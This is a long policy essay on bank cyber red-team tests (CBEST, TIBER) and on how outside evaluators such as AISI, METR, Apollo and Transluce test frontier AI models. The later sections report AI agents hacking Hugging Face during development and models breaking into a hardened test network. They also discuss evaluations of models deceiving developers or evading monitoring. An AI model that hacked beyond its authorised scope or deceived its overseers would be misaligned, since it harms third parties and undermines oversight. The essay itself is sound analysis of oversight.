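A bank that repairs a weakness is presumably harder to attack, at least by that route. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2023), Woods and Seymour reviewed studies of security measures and found that the most effective was managing the "attack surface", which means limiting the systems and services that an attacker can reach. Installing software updates promptly came second. CBEST testers found systems without updates in both 2024 and 2025, so a test that led a firm to update them sooner could well prevent an attack.

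But Woods and Seymour studied security measures, not tests. A test helps only if the testers find a weakness that matters and the firm repairs the cause, keeps it repaired and doesn't neglect something else in the meantime. Woods and Seymour also note that no authority collects evidence on security measures and ranks them by how well they work, so supervisors who order threat-led tests have no official ranking of even the basic measures.

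Comparing incidents before and after the tests would be misleading, because attacks were becoming more common. According to the FSB, Dutch banks reported twice as much in cyber-related losses in 2020 as in 2018, although all the critical institutions had been tested by late 2019. The losses might have been higher without the tests.

Comparing tested firms with untested ones has other problems. Supervisors choose firms whose failure would do great damage, and these are also attractive to attackers. *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, by DNB and Deutsche Bundesbank, advises firms to wait until they have basic defences, a working security team and experience with simpler tests. Tested firms may therefore suffer more attacks because of their size but fewer successful ones because they were already better defended, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

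Incident reports are also hard to interpret. According to an official at the Eurofi seminar, 38% of the major incidents that banks report involve changes to their own technology, such as a faulty update. A threat-led test probably would not prevent many of those. Defenders may also learn from a test to notice intruders they would once have missed, so a bank could report more incidents even though it had become safer.

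### A study that could find out

Supervisors could learn much more by choosing at random which firms to test first. The tested and untested firms would then be similar on average, both in their defences and in their appeal to attackers.

The Netherlands has a suitable scheme called Advanced Red Teaming (ART), which DNB launched in 2024 as a lighter test for firms that are not ready for TIBER or don't need it. Firms choose from modules such as physical break-ins, network security and incident response. The FSB reports that about 50 firms could take an ART test and that ten had done so in 2025 by the time of its review. Since most of the 50 have to wait anyway, choosing the order at random would not deprive anyone of a test.

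The study might work as follows:

1. DNB identifies 50 firms that are ready for a test and have not had one recently.
2. It draws lots to choose 25 firms for testing in the first year. The other 25 wait.
3. The first group takes the tests and has a year to carry out repairs.
4. Another team of testers then tries the same short list of attack steps at all 50 firms, without knowing which firms belong to which group.
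5. Researchers compare how many steps succeeded, how many the defenders noticed and how long they took to respond.

The waiting firms would get their full tests afterwards. DNB expects that one test manager can prepare five to seven ART tests a year, so the first group would keep four or five managers busy for a year. The short attacks would also need testers and officials, so the study would be expensive but not unrealistic.

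The researchers should also record real incidents, but 50 firms are too few to show clearly whether the tests reduce them. If one firm in five would normally suffer a serious cyberattack during the study, the waiting group would have about five attacks. If the tests halved the risk, the tested group would have two or three, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Pooling data from several countries and years would help. Very severe attacks would still be too rare to compare, since an official at the Eurofi seminar said the financial sector had not yet experienced a major one.

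The short attacks would give a quicker answer, and their standard list of steps would allow a fair comparison, but they would lack the tailored scenarios that make a threat-led test realistic. The waiting firms might also strengthen their defences because they know a test is coming, which would make the tests look less effective than they are.

Results from smaller Dutch firms might not apply to Europe's largest banks. To study those banks, the ECB could vary the order of testing within the first three-year cycle of compulsory tests and compare banks tested in the first year with those due in the third. Many large banks have already taken voluntary tests, so the study would measure the effect of another test rather than a first one. If the ECB objects that the riskiest banks should go first, it could test those immediately and draw lots to order the rest.

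### Learning, secrecy and the case for publishing more

Critics of the tests have a reasonable case. Hunt calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and argues for more automated testing of defences, with continuous monitoring of risks and repairs. His firm advises on resilience, so he may have a commercial interest in what firms do between tests, but he also considers external tests valuable. A test covers only the functions and systems in its scope, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the bank. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of a bank's later improvement came from the test. Because no authority publishes results by firm, outsiders cannot check whether a particular bank improved.

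The authorities' main reply is that the tests are meant to help banks learn. DNB and the Bundesbank call TIBER "primarily a learning exercise", in which defenders should be allowed to make mistakes. Wassink says board members on the control team sometimes grasp the danger only when they see how far the testers got. In one test, the testers placed ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The directors then had to decide under pressure whether to pay, and learned that they should have discussed it beforehand.

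The Dutch designed their scheme around this aim. One concern during planning in 2016 was that institutions would avoid a "daring" test if a finding might lead to immediate action by the supervisor. DNB therefore placed the test team in its central banking arm, away from supervision. Each institution told its supervisor about the results itself, provided a summary and let officials read the details on its own premises. Wassink's team worked in a separate room and used code names for firms.

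Secrecy also helped firms learn from each other. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, DNB held confidential meetings for small groups of experts, who decided during the meeting what to reveal. They were willing to share if they could choose what to say and say it in person rather than in writing. A public report on each bank would probably have ended these conversations. It could also have shown criminals where to attack and frightened customers about weaknesses the bank was already fixing.

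These are good reasons not to publish results by firm. Given the learning argument, the lack of a pass mark is not a serious fault either. But the complaint about missing evidence still stands, because learning should have visible effects. If Thornbury's defenders learned from their first test, they should detect a similar attack sooner in the second. An authority that calls the tests a success because firms learn from them should be able to show that they do.

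The argument is also weaker now than when Dutch institutions volunteered for the tests. DORA requires the largest firms to take them, and the FSB notes that the Dutch authorities have a legal mandate to make the tests part of supervision. The public has a stronger claim to know whether the tests work when a public authority can compel a firm to spend a year on one.

Authorities could publish much more without exposing any bank. Useful figures would include the share of flags that testers captured with and without a leg-up, the typical time defenders took to notice the testers, and the share of repairs that firms finished on schedule. In a small country with only a few tests a year, readers might guess which bank was behind a bad result, so the authority could combine several years of results or leave publication to the ECB. The Bank of England has already published a total of 469 successful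 tactics, and could make that figure far more informative by adding the number of failed attempts.

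## How long a test result or an accreditation stays valid

An EU attestation records only that a test took place under the rules on certain dates, so it stays true. The conclusions people draw from the test about how secure the bank is today go out of date.

A test result stays valid for as long as it is good evidence of how the bank would cope with a real attack. It can become outdated because the bank changes, for example by replacing its payment software, buying a competitor or losing its best security analyst. It can also become outdated because attackers learn new techniques, even if the bank stays the same.

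If the testers captured a flag, the finding stays valid until the bank repairs the weakness, and better attackers only make the repair more urgent. A finding that they failed to capture a flag may no longer be valid the next time attackers' tools improve. Supervisors should therefore be most careful with old evidence that a defence held.

An accreditation or certificate is valid for as long as it shows that its holder can do the work. Regular renewal helps when staff leave or people forget what they learned, but not when the work itself changes. A tester who retakes the same examination every few years shows only that they still have the skills that mattered when it was written.

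### A timeline for one bank

Suppose UK supervisors wrote to Thornbury in December 2025 and will write again three years later, the normal interval in the EU. With a 12-month test and CBEST's usual phase lengths, the dates would be these:

| Event | Date | Months since the letter | Age of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors request the test | December 2025 | 0 | |
| Provider finishes the scenarios | April 2026 | 4 | New |
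| Attack phase ends, if on schedule | July 2026 | 7 | 3 months |
| Test closes | December 2026 | 12 | 8 months |
| Supervisors stop tracking repairs | June to December 2027, or later | 18 to 24 | 14 to 20 months |
| Supervisors request the next test | December 2028 | 36 | 32 months |
| Provider finishes new scenarios | April 2029 | 40 | 36 months |

Thornbury's next test, in 2029, will use new scenarios. The age of the 2026 scenarios matters because, until then, they are the scheme's latest account of who might attack the bank and how. The evidence about Thornbury's defenders is almost as old, at 29 months when the second letter arrives.

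The gap would be longer if the three years ran from the end of the first test, and the scenarios would then be 44 months old when supervisors asked for the next test. A European bank that used all six months allowed for preparation would have somewhat newer scenarios after three years, about 29 months old, but only because it had taken longer to prepare.

Slow repairs leave known weaknesses open during this time. If Thornbury needs until December 2027 to replace its login system, a weakness that testers found there in July 2026 will stay open for 17 months.

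### How quickly attackers are improving

In November 2026 the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026), the regulators believe advanced AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days, instead of the weeks or months they once needed. The practices are not binding, and the regulators kept them separate from their formal expectations of firms.

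*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that AI also reduces the skill an attack requires. In a threat-led test, the intelligence provider ranks attackers partly by their capability. In April 2026, Thornbury's provider might have dismissed a small criminal gang as too unskilled to reach the payment software. If the gang can now get that skill from an AI model, the ranking is wrong, even though Thornbury hasn't changed.

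In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Firms also reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, but that total doesn't show how many involved AI.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a stronger warning on 1 December. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier AI changes every organisation's risk calculation. The NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. fromIT sells security services and so gains from urgent warnings, but it points out that none of the NCSC's advice is new.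 The NCSC wants organisations to do familiar things faster. Its advice, as listed in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), includes installing updates within hours and exposing fewer systems to the internet.

The NCSC was writing about risk analyses in general, but a CBEST threat intelligence report is one kind of risk analysis. On a three-year cycle, a bank that received a report in 2025 might not get another until 2028.

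The warning followed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

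GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in that title are presumably its fastest run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a bank in several ways. It had automatic protection software but no security team to notice and respond to intruders. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, which restrict their use for hacking. It also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Thornbury's network would be larger and messier, with cloud services, real staff and old systems,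 some of which could make an attack easier.

Thornbury can learn more from the pace of improvement than from the result on any single network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into a well-defended one. In Thornbury's timeline, the same eight months pass between the completion of the scenarios and the end of the test.

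By contrast, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that AI agents lose track of passwords, connections and routes between the stages of an attack. But most of those studies must have used older models than the two that solved Zero Energy, so evidence about what AI can't do may go out of date even faster than evidence about a bank's defences.

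Many CBEST findings stay valid longer, because any intruder, human or machine, can exploit exposed passwords and lax helpdesks. Thornbury should fix these weaknesses.

### What testers use AI for

In late 2026, CREST published *AI and the Future of Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a study based on a survey of 26 testing companies and two round-table discussions, with a focus on financial services. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 21 of the companies (81%) used AI beyond experiments. They used it most often for reports and assessments, then for researching targets and preparing attacks. Sixty-five percent expected AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within 12 months.

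Eleven companies that carry out regulated tests answered questions about autonomous AI, and none of them let AI perform testing activities on its own, although one company that does commercial tests did.

Their caution is understandable on a bank's live systems. Of the companies surveyed, 68% ranked losing control of the test and its scope among their three biggest risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee writes in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult it is to control AI agents. If an agent strayed from Thornbury's network into a supplier's, where the testers would have no permission to be, it could interrupt a service that other banks use.

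The survey is too small to show how common autonomous attacks are. Even if 24% of all companies that run regulated tests allowed them, a random sample of 11 would miss all of those companies about one time in twenty. The sample was probably not random, since companies could choose whether to take part. It did cover ten countries, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026).

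CREST also has an interest in finding that AI needs expert supervision, because its members sell the work of skilled people and it accredits companies for using AI responsibly. An earlier CREST study of ordinary penetration tests, which Simpson (2026) announced in March, also found that companies relied on people for the riskier stages. The two studies agree, but CREST produced both. Supervisors could check the finding themselves, because they meet the testers every week during a test.

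Among companies that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic, but they were judging their own work. A fairer check would be to give analysts several attack plans, some prepared with AI and some without, and ask which best matched the real attackers' past attacks.

AI could also make scenarios worse. Biases in a model or its training data can produce generic attacks, so that a state-backed group and a criminal gang look much the same. A scenario that AI wrote this week might describe how a group behaved two years ago, which would be hard to notice because the document is new. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, cautioned that an attack can look convincing without reflecting a real threat.

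### When the testers have to wait

Human approval makes a test safer, but it can make the simulated attack slower than a real one. Suppose the testers' AI tool finds an administrator's password at 11 p.m., but a tester doesn't approve its use until 8 a.m. At 7 a.m., Thornbury's analysts notice something odd and lock the account. The defenders stop the simulated attack in time, but a criminal who let AI work overnight without approval would have been using the account for eight hours.

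The bank might then believe that its defenders are fast enough when they aren't. CREST recommends that testers document such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. At Thornbury, the report should state how long the tool waited and how long the defenders took to respond, so that readers can see that the defenders succeeded only because the attack had paused.

This problem will grow as banks automate their defences. In May 2026, UK authorities asked firms to consider AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to that of AI-driven attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). A test that stops for approval at every step can't show whether those defences are fast enough.

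Testers could reduce the delays by asking the bank to approve certain low-risk actions in advance, such as searching shared folders for passwords. Network restrictions and automatic stop conditions would limit the damage if the tool did something unintended. For riskier steps, the testers could run the attack at full speed against a copy of the system during purple teaming. That would measure the software's speed, but not how quickly analysts react when they don't expect an attack.

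Confidentiality limits the testers too. In CREST's survey, 92% of companies thought they needed a client's explicit approval before sending its information to an outside AI service. Thornbury might reasonably refuse, and the testers would then have to run a model on their own computers. That model could be weaker than the one a criminal uses.

### Accreditation for tests that use AI

In CREST's survey, 92% of companies said checking AI's technical output was an essential skill for the next year, and 88% expected to need more testers who know about AI. If they are right, a certificate from an examination that doesn't cover this skill will become weaker evidence that its holder can run a modern test.

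The EU's criteria have a similar weakness because they measure experience in years. A manager could have gained most of the required five years before AI played much part in attacks or tests.

CREST responded in July 2026 with an optional accreditation for companies that use AI in penetration tests, which adds to the ordinary penetration testing accreditation. An independent assessment examines how the company governs its use of AI. CREST says the aim is to ensure that this use is controlled, authorised and professionally supervised. Companies that break the requirements face CREST's usual complaints and disciplinary process. Benson told Infosecurity Magazine that this makes the accreditation stronger than a voluntary promise.

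Thornbury can't treat CREST's accreditation as proof that a company is ready for a threat-led test. At launch, CREST listed separate requirements for AI in threat-led testing as "coming soon". The accreditation also concerns how responsibly a company uses AI, and even perfectly supervised tools could miss important weaknesses.

*CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the first ten companies had the accreditation by early September, about five weeks after applications opened. Benson had said at the launch that CREST wanted members to qualify soon, so these companies may have prepared well in advance. Alternatively, the requirements may be easy to meet. Knowing how many applicants CREST turned down would help show which explanation is right.

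CREST's AI working group will keep revising the requirements. This is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but two companies with the same accreditation may have met different standards. A bank should ask which version a company passed and when, and CREST could list the version and date on its register.

### Ways to keep the evidence current

Testing more often can't solve the problem alone, unless the tests themselves become much quicker. With a two-year cycle, Thornbury's scenarios would be 20 months old when supervisors requested the next test, instead of 32, and an authority with 30 firms would have to start 15 tests a year instead of ten. With a one-year cycle, it would have to start 30, and each bank would receive the letter requesting its next test as the last one closed, before it had finished the repairs. The scenarios would still be eight months old by then, and AI's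 hacking ability changed a great deal in eight months of 2026.

Supervisors could instead order a test when something important changes. CBEST already lets them request one after an incident, and they could do the same when a bank replaces its payment software or merges with another bank. These events affect one bank at a time, so the extra work would be manageable.

A sudden improvement in attackers' tools affects every bank at once. If AISI's result had triggered a full test at all 30 firms, the authority would have needed three years' worth of tests immediately, and there might not have been enough qualified testers. A better response would be to ask each bank's intelligence provider to review the old scenarios and say which it would now change. Supervisors could then prioritise the banks whose scenarios had changed most.

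Continuous testing is best at catching changes in the bank's own systems. In their November practices, the UK regulators encouraged firms to move from periodic checks to constant monitoring for flaws, wrong settings and other gaps, starting with internet-facing systems. With such monitoring, Thornbury could find a forgotten server within days of somebody connecting it.

AI could make some of this cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in AISI's test, an attack every week would cost less than $9,000 a year. A bank would spend far more on building a realistic copy of its network and paying experts to check the results, and it would need access to a model that would carry out the attacks. The regulators warn that advanced AI can give different results when it repeats the same assessment, so one clean result proves little. Automated tests on a copy would not show whether Thornbury's helpdesk believes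 a convincing caller or whether its analysts notice an intruder on an ordinary night, so the bank would still need occasional covert tests.

The Bank of England also plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, known as CORST, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. It will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. (The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario is a separate exercise, and AI is only one of the options for its next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).)

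CORST should help answer how long customers would be unable to make payments after a successful attack, which CBEST leaves open. Because a stress test can start from the assumption that the attack has succeeded, it won't provide newer evidence on whether an attacker could get in.

The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. It could add a review date to every scenario and to every finding that a defence held. Supervisors would then know which of Thornbury's old results to question first when attackers' tools improved.

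## How outside testing of frontier AI models is arranged now

Outside organisations already test models for frontier AI developers. How closely each arrangement resembles a threat-led test of a bank depends on who orders the test, who chooses the testers, who pays them, who sets the scope, who sees the full report, and who can compel the company to fix what the testers find. In CBEST, supervisors order the test and follow up on the fixes, the bank chooses and pays the testers, and the two sides agree on the scope. In tests of AI models, the developer usually decides most of these things.

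### From finished models to work inside the company

Until recently, developers mostly invited outsiders to test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and describes this as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, those teams tested how well the model could hack and plan laboratory work, and whether it deceived people or evaded oversight. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the UK and US government institutes and three private organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) among its outside testers. It gave them early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release.

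Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks such tests come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

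Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it gains if developers accept the argument. But bank supervisors reason in much the same way when they insist on testing live systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him citing banking as a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

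The precedent fits only in part, because a supervisor who works inside a bank represents a public authority and has legal powers, while the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted are private and work at the companies' invitation.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes but can make it redact certain sensitive findings.

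Redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

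Readers must therefore accept much of METR's reasoning on trust. The public learns even less about a CBEST test, because the Bank of England publishes nothing about individual banks, but supervisors read most of the material withheld from the public. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is private, and no supervisor has similar access.

Even so, it helps to have an outsider who has read the full version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible,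 but only someone with the private figures could see how close the speed-up was to two.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a review of an earlier report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the same kind of risk. METR then published an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An evaluator without legal powers, such as METR, can apparently get a company to correct a document, but getting it to delay a profitable model would be harder.

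Gyges makes this point more strongly, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges was writing in September, before the team had started work. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from criticising, but they don't resolve the objection about authority.

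### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators

Several developers give METR access to their models and free usage. Most of its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much outside funding can keep operating if it loses a developer's goodwill, but it would also lose access to that developer's models.

Anthropic's other main evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

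That concession fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by polluting plants often reported false readings. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with developers for reasons unrelated to testing. Its size and reputation reduce this incentive, since it has many other clients and could lose a good deal if it overlooks something serious.

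Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A CBEST tester's contract, by contrast, contains standard clauses that the Bank of England wrote.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations with different tasks:

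- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit flaws in scoring.
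- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says all four are good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. A company that helps repair a system is not well placed to judge it independently. The EU's rules for bank tests treat this dual role as a conflict of interest.

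Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the agreement. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI decides whether the team can see more than the agreement allows. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

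OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its team will study at least one. If the team found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception by an unreleased model, it could not tell the public, even though Apollo's main argument for working inside companies is that the worst risks may arise before release.

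Someone other than OpenAI's managers would still hear about it, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there too. The committee is the nearest thing in this agreement to a CBEST supervisor, because it receives an unredacted report from someone who is not on the company's payroll. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance. Under CBEST, the Bank of England wants to see Thornbury's test report for itself, even though Thornbury's board also reads it.

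### What employees may tell the assessors

Conversations with a company's employees are valuable because they can reveal concerns that documents do not. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts how Apollo can use what employees say. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system misses part of the internal traffic, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

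The rule has some merit, since an engineer could be mistaken or out of date, but it also lets the company delay or weaken an embarrassing finding. Other terms are better for Apollo. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

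Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo's evaluators, but the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might well not raise it if the company would hear about it first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

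OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A six-week pilot is a reasonable time to find out which restrictions are necessary, but the programme doesn't yet meet Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for security flaws that criminals could exploit, which is partly why bank supervisors keep test findings confidential. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's own safety tests are poor, because secrecy then mainly protects the company's reputation.

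### Government testers in Britain

The UK government tests frontier AI models itself, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI's officials design the tests, carry them out and write the reports, whereas bank supervisors steer private specialists who do the testing.

AISI avoids several of CBEST's weaknesses. The developer doesn't pay its testers, so they have no fee to lose by reporting bad news. They see models from competing developers and can compare them on the same test. They can also use government intelligence.

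AISI's work is also evidence that a public authority can employ enough skilled people to run such tests. Its simulated Zero Energy network, for example, took considerable expertise to build. METR lists AISI as a partner, but AISI doesn't depend on private companies for its results.

AISI has far less authority over AI developers than the Bank of England, as a financial supervisor, has over Thornbury. The government gave it no legal right to demand a model, so it tests by agreement with developers, who decide which models it can see, how early, and with which safeguards turned off. If AISI found a model dangerous, it could advise the developer, warn ministers or publish its results, but it could not forbid the release.

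Developers have reasons to cooperate, because AISI's officials find problems for free and refusing would look bad. But these reasons are weakest when a developer most wants to avoid scrutiny, for example when it is racing a competitor to release a model that did badly in the developer's own tests.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on those whose models could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, gives these companies a way to show that they meet their duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

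Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The developer appoints these evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk they are studying, technical skill and experience, and suitable protection for confidential information. These criteria are looser than the EU's requirements for bank testers, which specify how many years of experience and earlier assignments testers need.

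The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

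EU rules for banks make a similar exception for shortages, but the authority can block the contract. Under the code, the developer decides for itself that nobody suitable is available and explains why in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must also justify the choice of evaluators and include their findings where available, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office therefore sees evidence from the outside tests but has no test manager following them as they happen.

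The AI Office, however, has legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer has provided insufficient information, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

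Appointing independent experts resembles the UK's skilled-person reviews of banks, since the authority can pick the experts and they report to it. It is a way to investigate a problem, not a routine test. The AI Office would need enough expertise to direct the experts, and it can get some of that from outside, as it already does through technical assistance from METR. However, METR depends on developers for access, so the AI Office would have to watch for conflicts of interest if it relied on METR to judge one of them.

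### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable law, but several developers have made voluntary commitments to President Trump. According to Anthropic's description of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

An outside review of an AI company might check whether the company follows its own safety procedures or test its model, without doing both. A bank has to submit to both kinds of scrutiny, because supervisors inspect its management and order simulated attacks.

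Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline the White House announced on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because this is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, the companies may have to adjust the auditors' contracts afterwards.

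The companies hire their own auditors, as banks hire their own testers in CBEST, but no authority can reject their choice or refuse to recognise a weak audit. The accord also doesn't give an auditor's findings legal force. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of meeting the accord, according to Mowshowitz, even though it designed the programme itself. Public commitments put some pressure on companies, especially when journalists can compare them with a deadline, but companies can reinterpret them more easily than a legal duty.

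### Proposals in Congress

Four proposals in Washington would go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October.

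| Proposal | Testing and evaluators | Power to act on the results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Proposal; not law |
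| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside developers | Government can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence | Government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |

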